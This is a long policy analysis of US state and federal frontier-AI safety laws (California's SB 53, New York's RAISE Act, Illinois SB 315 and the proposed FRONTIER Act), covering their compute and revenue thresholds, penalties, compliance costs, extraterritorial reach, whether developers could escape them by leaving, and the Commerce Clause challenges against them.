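The most visible legal fight was over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have hastened the change, but the administration was not solely responsible for it, since Polis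 had already supported a pause on state AI laws in 2025. The administration also did not win a ruling it could use against another state.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with federal regulation. A policy statement would not bind a court, and this one was still a proposal at the end of November. The statement would be hard to use against SB 53, which does not require companies to change a model's answers.

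The order's AI Litigation Task Force does not appear to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The administration had its clearest success against a frontier measure in Utah, where it did not need an executive order.

### The administration's own restrictions

The administration was telling states to leave AI development alone while restricting frontier models itself. An executive order at the beginning of June asked some companies to give the government 30 days to review their models before release, and presented the request as voluntary. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the order's title as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security.

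On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice. LawAI objects that officials used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process.

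The administration can defend these restrictions without giving up its case against state laws. Federal officials have access to classified information and control exports, and a single federal decision applies nationwide. This defense is consistent with the March framework, which treated AI development as a national security matter that states should leave to the federal government.

The restrictions are much harder to reconcile with the claim that the United States can't risk slowing its developers. Losing its best models for 19 days sets a company back equally whether the order comes from the federal government or California. The Commerce Department evidently thought that some dangers justified such a setback. If so, the administration has to explain why publishing a safety framework, which takes far less time, would give China the lead.

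Officials may have thought that the withdrawal protected the American lead, since export controls exist to keep technology away from rivals. But that reasoning implies that slowing a developer can sometimes help against a foreign rival. Opponents of SB 1047 did not allow for this when they said the bill would weaken national security.

The restrictions show that the administration was willing to accept some delay for safety, but they don't show how much harm, if any, the 19-day delay did. The administration may have been right about the race and still made a mistake in June, and Chinese companies may have gained from it. A withdrawal from the market need not stop research. A fixed 30-day review would push back each public release by a month, but the delays would not add up if the developer kept working on its next model during the review.

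The FRONTIER Act would limit the government's freedom to repeat them. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. But the limit applies only to restrictions based on such a risk "in whole or in substantial part". An official who justified an export order mainly as a way to keep a model out of foreign hands might still avoid Section 8's hearings and deadlines.

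## Which developers the thresholds cover

The three frontier laws that states have enacted place no duties on a company until it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The expensive duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These thresholds are relevant to opponents' frequent claim that frontier laws would crush start-ups.

The figures below for SB 1047 and SB 53 come from the bill texts in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). New York's figures come from the bill as passed and the amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois thresholds come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the penalties come from DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety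 Measures Act* (2026). The federal figures come from a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| | Compute (operations) | Cost or spending | Revenue | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Over $100 million of compute, or $10 million for fine-tuning | None | 10% of the training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
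| RAISE Act as passed | Over 10^26, with no minimum for distilled models | Over $100 million of compute per model, or $5 million if distilled; over $100 million in total | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | None | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 | None | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement |
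| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | None | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Over 10^26 | At least $1 billion on AI development (large) or $10 billion (very large) | Over $50 million (large) or $5 billion (very large) | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |

### How to count compute, cost and revenue

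The three enacted laws add up the computing used for a model's original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning means training a model further on extra data, and reinforcement learning means training it by rewarding good outputs. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which crosses the threshold. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had no rule for adding up the stages.

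SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not cover a start-up just because it fine-tunes a frontier model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and spends $200,000 on fine-tuning it. The result is arguably still a frontier model, because the original training run counts toward the threshold. But both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet that threshold in training the model, and the start-up has not.

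Illinois's wording is looser. The version the state Senate passed defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A lawyer could argue that the first company's computing counts toward the start-up's total. A court seems unlikely to accept that argument, and even if it did, the start-up would have only the light duties of a developer below the revenue threshold.

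SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the compute cost more than $10 million. The bill's definition of a modified copy seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the original developer would not have been responsible for cheaper fine-tuning by others. Legislators almost certainly meant the reverse, and opponents reasonably assumed so.

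SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act measured cost at average cloud prices when training began, regardless of what the developer paid. If a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. That costs more than $100 million only if a chip rents for more than about $3.60 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, a company can do more training before it reaches a fixed dollar threshold, but more companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold.

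The $500 million revenue threshold counts gross revenue from all of a developer's businesses in the previous calendar year. A retailer with $600 million in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained a big enough model. A start-up whose revenue jumped from $50 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 would not qualify until January 2027. None of the three state laws adjusts the $500 million for inflation, though SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar thresholds every year.

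The revenue of a developer's affiliates also counts. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A minority investment from a large technology company would not normally add that company's revenue to the developer's, but a takeover would. Companies controlled by the same venture capital fund could be affiliates of one another, though this would matter only if one of them had trained a frontier model.

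The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, and it uses a 36-month lookback period. A developer must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier.

### Four companies

A start-up with twelve employees that sells a contract-review tool built on a leading laboratory's model would have no duties under any of the six texts, because it trains no models. It would also have none if it fine-tuned an open-weight model for $200,000, apart from the small doubt about Illinois's wording.

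Another start-up trains its own small model with 10^24 operations, which is 1 percent of the compute threshold. This would take a hundred chips about 116 days and cost about $1 million at $3.60 per chip-hour. This start-up has no duties under any of the six texts either. Even if it distilled the model from a frontier model, the cost would still be far below the original RAISE Act's $5 million threshold for distilled models.

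The third company has raised a lot of money but earns little. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $200 million. Its revenue is $100 million a year, and it has spent $1.5 billion on AI development in three years. Its duties would vary widely:

- **SB 53.** With each new model, it must publish the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, its website and a way to contact it. It must report critical safety incidents, must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must not punish safety staff who report dangers.
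- **RAISE Act as amended.** The duties are the same, except that it has 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days and there is no whistleblower protection.
- **Illinois SB 315.** It has California's duties with New York's 72-hour deadline.
- **SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed.** It would have had every duty of a leading laboratory, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because neither bill had a revenue threshold.
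- **FRONTIER Act.** It would be a large developer, so it would need a safety framework, a yearly outside audit and a registration.

The penalty clause in SB 53 and the main one in the amended RAISE Act cover only large frontier developers. The third company could therefore skip its report without risking the $1 million fine, though California's attorney general might try to use the Unfair Competition Law, which carries smaller penalties.

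The spending threshold would bring the third company into the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, but only because it has some revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue when New York was debating the RAISE Act, would be covered only if it trained a frontier model, and then only in the lowest tier, however much it spent.

The last example is a leading laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. Under SB 53 it has all of the third company's duties and must also publish and follow a safety framework. In each model report, it must summarise its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must let safety staff report dangers anonymously.

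New York also requires an ownership statement and a share of the new office's costs, which the law does not cap. Illinois adds its own statement and fee from 2027 and the audit from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois's framework requirement also begins only in 2028, but the delay makes little difference to a laboratory that already publishes one for California.

SB 1047 would have required this laboratory to have a shutdown capability, a safety protocol and yearly audits, and would have banned it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The original RAISE Act included the protocol and the ban but not the shutdown capability or the audits. The FRONTIER Act would put the laboratory in the highest tier and require it to have a licensed assessor as well as an auditor.

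### How large the burden is

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue, and a $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent. For the laboratory with $10 billion in revenue, the same penalties are 0.01 and 0.03 percent. Penalties apply per violation, so a company that broke several promises could pay several times as much. But even a company at the $500 million threshold would have to incur fifty maximum fines under SB 53 for the total to reach 10 percent of its revenue.

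The earlier bills could have hurt the third company much more. For a first violation that caused harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million, a fifth of the company's annual revenue. The original RAISE Act would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A company that can spend $200 million on a training run could probably pay such a fine, but the loss would matter to its investors. Opponents' concern about well-funded start-ups with little revenue was reasonable in 2024 and early 2025, and legislators largely addressed it by adding a revenue threshold.

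The FRONTIER Act would restore some of that exposure. A single violation that the third company left uncorrected for 100 days could cost it $100 million, a full year's revenue. Courts rarely impose the maximum, but the bill's sponsors clearly did not think heavy penalties would ruin American competitiveness.

A company has to pay for compliance regularly, even if it is never fined. If a company with $500 million in revenue hired ten people at $400,000 a year each to write its framework, run the reporting system and deal with regulators, it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8 percent of revenue. A laboratory with twenty times the revenue and four times as many compliance staff would spend 0.16 percent. These figures are illustrative and leave out the Illinois audit and the time researchers spend on paperwork. But the extra cost may be lower, because the major developers had already adopted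 safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in SB 53.

If those numbers are roughly right, complying costs more than the largest fine for a first violation. That should worry the law's supporters more than its opponents, because the fine would then be a weak reason to comply, and the law would depend more on repeated penalties, bad publicity and customers' reactions.

The claim that these laws would crush start-ups is therefore wrong for nearly all start-ups. It would be more plausible if the laws made large developers withhold the models that start-ups build on, as the AI Alliance feared in New York, but the enacted laws give developers little reason to withhold them. None of these laws bans a release or makes a developer responsible for modified copies.

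A company's obligations rise sharply at $500 million in revenue, from publishing a few basic facts to running a full safety programme. No company would turn away tens of millions of dollars in sales to save a few million on compliance, though some might delay hiring or restructure to stay below a threshold like this. The affiliate rule makes it hard to hide revenue in a sister company.

### Leading models below the compute threshold

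If Anthropic trained its next leading Claude model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the model would not be a frontier model under any of the three state laws, however capable it was.

Anthropic would almost certainly still be covered. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit, so one large model in the past is enough.

Several duties under SB 53 apply only to frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a new model that fell outside that definition. If that model escaped Anthropic's control and injured someone, SB 53 would encourage but not require the company to report the incident to the state. The quarterly summaries of internal risks also cover only frontier models.

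Other duties apply to the company as a whole, so Anthropic must have a safety framework and review it every year, whether or not it has recently released a large model. But the framework only has to cover its frontier models, so it could lawfully leave out smaller models. The Illinois audit has the same limit because it checks compliance with the framework and transparency rules. New York and Illinois require an ownership statement only from a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model.

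SB 53's whistleblower protections extend to dangers from any "foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose model of any size. A safety employee at Anthropic could therefore report a catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model and be protected under SB 53. An employee with the same worry at a company that had never crossed the compute threshold would have to rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law.

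The original RAISE Act's rule on distilled models might have covered some models below the compute threshold, but Hochul's rewrite dropped it.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds leave the same gap. A company could spend $10 billion on AI and have no duties under the bill if it kept every model at or below 10^26 operations. The commerce secretary could not use the bill's emergency power against those models either.

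This gap weakens the foreign-rival argument, because the state frontier laws would place no conditions on the release of a leading model if its developer could build it below the threshold. The gap is also a problem for supporters of the laws, who wanted the public to know what the leading companies had tested before a release. A company may publish this information voluntarily, but SB 53 was supposed to make disclosure a legal duty.

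### Whether size is a poor proxy for risk

Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, but SB 53, which he signed, covers even fewer specialised models. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered any AI model above their thresholds, whereas SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 cover only general-purpose models trained on broad data. Under those three, a model trained solely on biological data would be exempt, whatever its size.

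Another form of the objection is that compute is a poor guide even to the capability of general-purpose models. A developer that learns to get more from each operation can make its next model more capable with less compute. A threshold that covered the leading models when legislators chose it will then miss some leading models, even though they are no less dangerous.

The best argument for counting operations is that a developer can plan its compute before training starts, but cannot know what a model will be able to do until it has trained and tested it. If dangerous abilities triggered the law, a company would not learn whether it was covered until after testing, and it might have a reason to test less. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when reviewing the law's definitions, to favour ones that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold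 is easy to apply early but harder for outsiders to verify, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much compute they used.

It is also worse for a threshold to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one. A small company whose large but harmless model is caught has to publish some basic facts and report serious incidents, but if the threshold misses a rich company's dangerous model, nobody has to tell the state when something goes wrong. That is a reason to accept a threshold that catches too many models, as long as the duties on small companies stay light.

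Revenue is a fairly good indicator of which companies can afford audits and compliance staff, though it is not meant to measure danger. It works badly for a laboratory that has billions from investors but no customers, so the FRONTIER Act's spending test is an improvement.

Legislators could close the gap at leading companies without covering start-ups. They could use revenue or AI spending to decide which companies are covered, and apply the main duties to every general-purpose model those companies release above a much lower compute threshold. The leading companies would have to write more reports, but the two start-ups in the earlier examples would still have no duties.

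### Whether legislators will lower the thresholds

Opponents worry that a narrow law will be widened once it is in place. SB 53's findings give them some reason to. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also wrote that these companies' models might become dangerous and "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. One aim of the review is to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development. If developers learn to build such models with less compute, the department could reasonably recommend a lower compute threshold. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the legislature would have to adopt any change, so companies would have a chance to fight it.

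Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027 and could have lowered them without a legislative vote. It could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, according to Inside Global Tech, so a start-up that trained its own models for less would still not have been covered.

So far, legislators have mostly narrowed coverage. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million and the maximum penalty at $10 million, and let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators changed all three provisions in response to opponents. New York likewise dropped a test that could have covered companies with no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials raise its thresholds by rule, but the sponsors mention no power to lower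 them in their summary.

This history is only modestly reassuring, because legislators made those concessions to get the bills passed. Changing one number in an existing law is easier than passing a new law, and a serious accident involving a small model could quickly change the politics. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by rule, which could increase the burden even if the thresholds stay the same.

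Lowering the revenue threshold would be more dangerous for start-ups than lowering the compute threshold. If California reduced the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a company could cross it by spending about $10 million on training, at $3.60 per chip-hour, but it would have only the light duties if it had little revenue. If California cut the revenue threshold to $100 million, a company with that much revenue would spend 4 percent of it on the same ten-person compliance team. That expense would be a good reason to oppose the cut, but it is a weak reason to oppose a law that sets the threshold at $500 million.

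## Whether a developer can escape a state law by leaving, and whether any has left

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not make a developer's duties depend on where it has its headquarters. A San Francisco developer could not escape California's SB 53 just by moving to Texas. It would also have to give up its customers in California.

### The words that tie a developer to a state

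The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no geographic condition in its definitions or its main duties. A frontier developer is "a person" who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, who doesn't have to be in California. Read literally, SB 53 would bind a Paris laboratory that has never had a Californian customer.

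A court would probably read SB 53 more narrowly. California's courts presume that a statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly said so. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also prevents a state's courts from hearing a case against a company that has too few ties to the state. A headquarters in San Francisco is clearly enough, and regular sales to Californians usually are too. So in practice SB 53 covers companies based in California or doing business there, which is how Wiener described SB 1047's reach in 2024.

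New York's amended RAISE Act covers a model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A Seattle company that sells New Yorkers access to its model deploys the model in the state. A company with no customers in New York could still have duties if a research team in Manhattan helped develop its model.

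In the final text, the Illinois General Assembly put the words "in whole or in part in this State" only in the section that requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The framework, audit and incident-reporting duties don't include those words, so a court would have to supply the territorial limit, as in California. The version that the state Senate passed set a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating a model in Illinois without filing the disclosure statement.

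Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) tells the law firm's clients that the three laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means "any major frontier developer in the world". This is a good practical guide, but it slightly understates the reach of the California and Illinois laws, whose main duties apply whether or not residents can use the developer's models.

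### Four ways to respond

A developer could move its headquarters, train its models in another state, withdraw its models from the state, or comply. The table shows which duties each choice would remove.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the headquarters, keep the customers | None, except perhaps whistleblower duties towards staff who no longer work there | None | None, with the same possible exception |
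| Train elsewhere | None | None, if New Yorkers can still use the model | None |
| Withdraw the models | None for a company based in California; probably all, in practice, for one with no other ties | All, if the company also stops developing and running the models there | The filing and fee, if the company also stops developing and running models there; probably the rest, in practice, if it has no other ties |
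| Comply | None | None | None |

SB 53's whistleblower protections may be an exception. They are in California's Labor Code, and a court might not apply them to someone who works in Austin for a company based in Austin. An opponent could fairly say that a company can escape this duty by moving. But the company would have to move its safety staff as well as its headquarters, and it would still have to meet the law's other requirements.

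Training elsewhere achieves nothing because SB 53 counts the operations in a training run without asking where the computers are.

Of these steps, only withdrawing from the market could free a developer from New York's law, and only if it has no relevant staff or servers in the state. Withdrawing would not free OpenAI from California's SB 53, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and the attorney general could still enforce the law against it. To escape, OpenAI would have to move out of California and block every customer there. Kwon predicted in 2024 that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, but he did not say that companies would stop serving customers there.

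### What withdrawal would cost

Dougherty reported that legislators estimate California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, though they have only about 20 percent of the population. She does not say how the legislators arrived at 40 percent, and they had some reason to prefer a high figure, so a lower one is worth trying too.

If its sales follow the legislators' estimate, a developer with $10 billion a year in US revenue would lose about $4 billion of it by withdrawing from all three states. It would also save the cost of serving those customers. If that cost is half of the lost revenue, the net loss is about $2 billion a year.

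The last section used an example of a laboratory this size employing forty compliance staff at $400,000 each, or $16 million a year. Withdrawing would therefore cost about 125 times as much as complying. If the three states brought in only 20 percent of the developer's revenue, in line with their share of the population, withdrawing would still cost more than 60 times as much.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

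- The developer loses every customer in the three states and none elsewhere. In reality, a bank with offices in Chicago and Dallas might cancel its whole contract, which would make the loss bigger. Some individual users would find a way around the block, which would make it smaller.
- Half of revenue is left after the cost of serving customers. At a quarter, the loss would be $1 billion.
- The compliance team is the whole cost of complying. This leaves out the Illinois audit, state fees and researchers' time.
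- Complying does not delay any release.

Opponents would dispute the last assumption, and a delay could indeed cost far more than salaries. But complying would have to cost this developer $2 billion a year, a fifth of its US revenue, before withdrawing made financial sense. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so it is hard to see what would cost that much. SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk" might have come closer to that cost if it had kept a major model off the market for months.

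Leaving one small state, however, could save the developer money if it doesn't already comply with a similar law elsewhere. A state with 0.2 percent of the market, roughly Vermont's share of the US population, would bring in $20 million in revenue, or $10 million after the cost of serving customers. If that state had the only frontier law in the country, and complying took the full $16 million team, the developer would save money by leaving. If the developer already complied with California's law and the small state had copied it, the extra work might cost $1 million, and the developer would stay.

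So a threat to withdraw is most believable when a small state requires something unusual, and least believable when several large states have the same requirement. Utah, with about 1 percent of the US population, would bring this developer about $100 million in revenue, or $50 million after the cost of serving customers. That is well above the cost of the compliance team, so the developer would have had little financial reason to leave over Fiefia's bill.

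Davis Wright Tremaine similarly calls the three enacted laws a de facto national standard, because it expects frontier developers to offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. That expectation may be less accurate for later entrants. Crowell & Moring mentions a projection that about 30 models will exceed the compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and some of those may come from companies with few American customers to lose.

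### Open-weight models and internal use

A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can block a state's users, at least roughly, by checking their billing addresses and the locations of their internet connections, but a company that publishes its model's weights can't take them back. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a legal argument for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, points out that even a licence forbidding use in New York might not protect a developer that has published its weights. Someone could ignore the licence and build a New York service on the model, and the state could then say the model was "deployed" there.

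A court might well excuse a developer that had honestly tried to keep its model out of the state. But Perault and Ramaswamy are right that the text does not settle this, and that withdrawal is much less dependable for an open-weight developer than for OpenAI. They also claim that every open-source developer in the country would have to comply, but they ignore the $100 million spending threshold in the RAISE Act as it then stood.

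Open weights also make the laws harder to enforce. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer under the amended RAISE Act if it only uses, hosts or builds on other companies' models. An American cloud company could therefore download a foreign model and offer it to New Yorkers without having duties under the act. The foreign developer would still have duties, including those for a safety framework, but the state might be unable to enforce them.

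Models that a company uses only internally raise a different problem, because no sale connects them to a state. SB 53 still covers them through the framework and the regular risk summaries that a large developer sends the state. Of these documents, only the transparency report isn't required until the company deploys the model to others.

New York's law has a gap because it applies only to models with one of the listed connections to the state, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms. If a company sells New Yorkers one model and keeps a more powerful one for its own researchers in Texas, the first is covered but the second apparently isn't, unless staff in New York helped to build it or use it. DLA Piper (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether any developer would come under one state's law and not the other's. One example would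 be a Texas laboratory that had customers in California but sold nothing in New York. California's law would also cover that laboratory's internal models.

A developer gains more from this gap than from moving its headquarters, because it can keep its most capable model internal for months. But a company based in California gains little from the gap while SB 53 is in force.

### Chinese developers

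As written, SB 53 covers a Chinese developer that serves Californians if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. The law's definition of a developer uses the term "a person" and does not mention nationality. Illinois defines a person to include any company or corporation, also without limiting nationality. A covered Chinese developer would have the same duties as an American one of the same size.

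Whether a state can enforce its law against a foreign company depends in practice on what the company has in the United States. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it runs data centres in the United States, so California would have something to collect from. A Chinese laboratory with no American office, staff or bank account could ignore the state's attorney general. He could sue and win by default, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to collect the money, since courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines.

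SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek civil penalties but doesn't mention blocking a model from the state. The penalties don't apply to any company below the law's revenue threshold, Chinese or American, even if it has an office in San Francisco.

Lehane had a point when he told Newsom in 2025 that Chinese companies were unlikely to follow state laws. California can enforce SB 53 against OpenAI and probably against Alibaba, but not against a Chinese laboratory that Californians reach only through a website. Such a laboratory saves only the small cost of complying, however. Fines under a federal law would be just as hard to collect in China, but federal agencies can restrict a foreign company's products across the country, which is a good reason to want federal rules for foreign developers.

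### The constitutional challenge

A company can't easily escape these laws by moving, so opponents argue that the laws regulate too much of what happens in other states. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

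Perault and Ramaswamy divide the dormant Commerce Clause into three rules. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. It may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test known as Pike balancing after a 1970 case. And it may not control conduct that occurs wholly outside its borders. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) observed that this last rule had received little attention in the debate over state AI laws.

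The frontier laws treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike, so Andreessen Horowitz's case rests on the burden and on conduct elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that:

- the RAISE Act would force a company in Seattle or Austin to publish information about safety decisions that its staff make and carry out there;
- small companies without lawyers would bear the highest relative costs. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent;
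- compulsory assessments of catastrophic risk might make products worse by drawing engineers away from everyday safety problems;
- open-weight developers have no dependable way to avoid the costs by leaving a state.

They wrote in September 2025, before SB 53 became law and before Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act. The revenue threshold in the enacted laws largely addresses their point about small companies. Their point about everyday safety problems could also apply to a large company, but they offer no evidence that this has happened. Their points about the laws' reach into other states and the position of open-weight developers remain.

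The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, wherever the farm was. Pork producers objected that the ban in effect told farmers in other states how to keep their pigs. The Court upheld the law. According to Perault and Ramaswamy's summary, it stressed that farmers could choose to change all their farms, change only enough to supply California, or stop selling there. The cost of complying did not by itself make the law unconstitutional.

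The justices disagreed about how much of the doctrine should survive. Three would have abandoned Pike balancing, but six wanted to keep it. Four of those six, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, thought the burden on farmers was serious, citing an estimated 9.2 percent rise in production costs. Perault and Ramaswamy write that these four would have invalidated the law, but Roberts proposed only to send the case back to a lower court. Lower courts still strike down some state laws for regulating business outside the state. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a Minnesota law that controlled the price of drug sales between out-of-state companies.

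R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI differs from pork because it involves interstate commerce and speech to a much greater degree. The point about speech is fair, but it mainly concerns the First Amendment. The point about commerce is weaker, because pork is also sold nationally, and an Indiana farmer who rebuilds his barns to satisfy California has probably changed more than a developer that publishes a document.

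The main reply is *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. In the early days of the internet, courts were suspicious of state rules because websites could not identify which state a user was in, but now they can. The essay relies on a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites and recognised how much the internet had changed. It argues that if companies can adapt their services to each state, one state's law no longer forces a change on the whole country.

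That works well for a feature that a company can switch on in one state, such as an age check, but less well for a safety framework, which describes how a company tests and protects a model it trains once for everybody. The better reply is that the three frontier laws barely affect the product, because a developer can publish its framework and report its incidents without changing the model people in Texas use.

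The Harvard Law Review essay also says that existing state AI laws do not claim to regulate conduct wholly outside the state. New York's law fits that description, and MultiState thinks its wording could help it survive a Commerce Clause challenge. SB 53 does not quite fit, since its text would cover the laboratory in Paris. A company with no Californian customers would have the best case against it. But under SB 53's terms, if one application of the law is found invalid, the others stay in force, so a court could protect that company and still let California apply the law to OpenAI.

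Ramaswamy and Perault returned to the subject in April 2026 with *The Evidence Gap*, which argues that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. They are probably right, but the lack of data hurts their side more, because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, and opponents of these laws have rarely produced an estimate of it.

Trump's December 2025 order made the Commerce Clause argument one of the grounds on which the litigation task force could sue. *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, from the Center for American Progress, traces that ground to Andreessen Horowitz and quotes LawAI, which found the argument "legally meritless" against the laws named in a leaked draft of the order. In The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*, John Bergmayer of the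 nonprofit Public Knowledge says that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time" and cites the pork case. "Meritless" is about right for SB 53 as it applies to companies in San Francisco, but it seems too strong for the law's most far-reaching applications.

The constitutional argument is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that developers will leave. If New York can regulate a company in Austin, as Perault and Ramaswamy complain, a company in Manhattan would not escape the law by moving to Austin. One could still argue that founders will leave because they see the law as a sign that the state is hostile to business, or because they expect worse laws to follow.

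### What developers have done since 2024

The evidence on developer flight is thin, and the best-known moves have other explanations.

**Headquarters.** In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, calling a new state law about schools and pupils' gender identity the final straw. A month later he supported SB 1047, so AI safety rules were clearly not his reason for leaving. In February 2026 SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, which had its main offices in Palo Alto. A count of headquarters might record this merger as a frontier developer moving from California to Texas. The merger didn't free xAI from SB 53. If anything, it added to the company's duties, because SpaceX's revenue now counts towards the $500 million threshold.

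OpenAI's decision to stay is also hard to interpret. In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, Attorney General Bonta announced that OpenAI had committed to remain in California. The commitment was part of an agreement that let OpenAI turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, still controlled by its nonprofit. Supporters of SB 53 therefore can't treat OpenAI's continued presence as proof that the law places little burden on developers.

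**Offices and data centres.** Developers have built some of their largest computing sites outside California, such as xAI's in Memphis and OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. These sites need enormous amounts of electricity and land, which are cheaper and quicker to get in those places. SB 53 applies regardless of where a developer's computers are, so building these sites elsewhere can't be an attempt to escape it.

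Taxes are a better reason to leave California than safety law. California's top personal income tax rate is 13.3 percent, and Texas has no personal income tax. Someone who moves to Austin stops paying California tax on most new salary, but their employer's duties under SB 53 barely change. If an executive moves and blames "regulation" in general, tax is a more likely motive than safety law.

When Newsom signed SB 53, his office cited Stanford figures showing that in 2024, the year of the fight over SB 1047, California had 15.7 percent of US job advertisements for AI work, against 8.8 percent in Texas and 5.8 percent in New York. But the figures cover every employer that wanted AI skills. They also predate SB 53, and one year's share does not show a trend.

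Investment totals are also a poor test of whether developers are leaving. Encina's figure for the Bay Area's share of start-up investment in 2023 could serve as a baseline, but a few very large investments in OpenAI or Anthropic can raise later figures even if many smaller companies are leaving.

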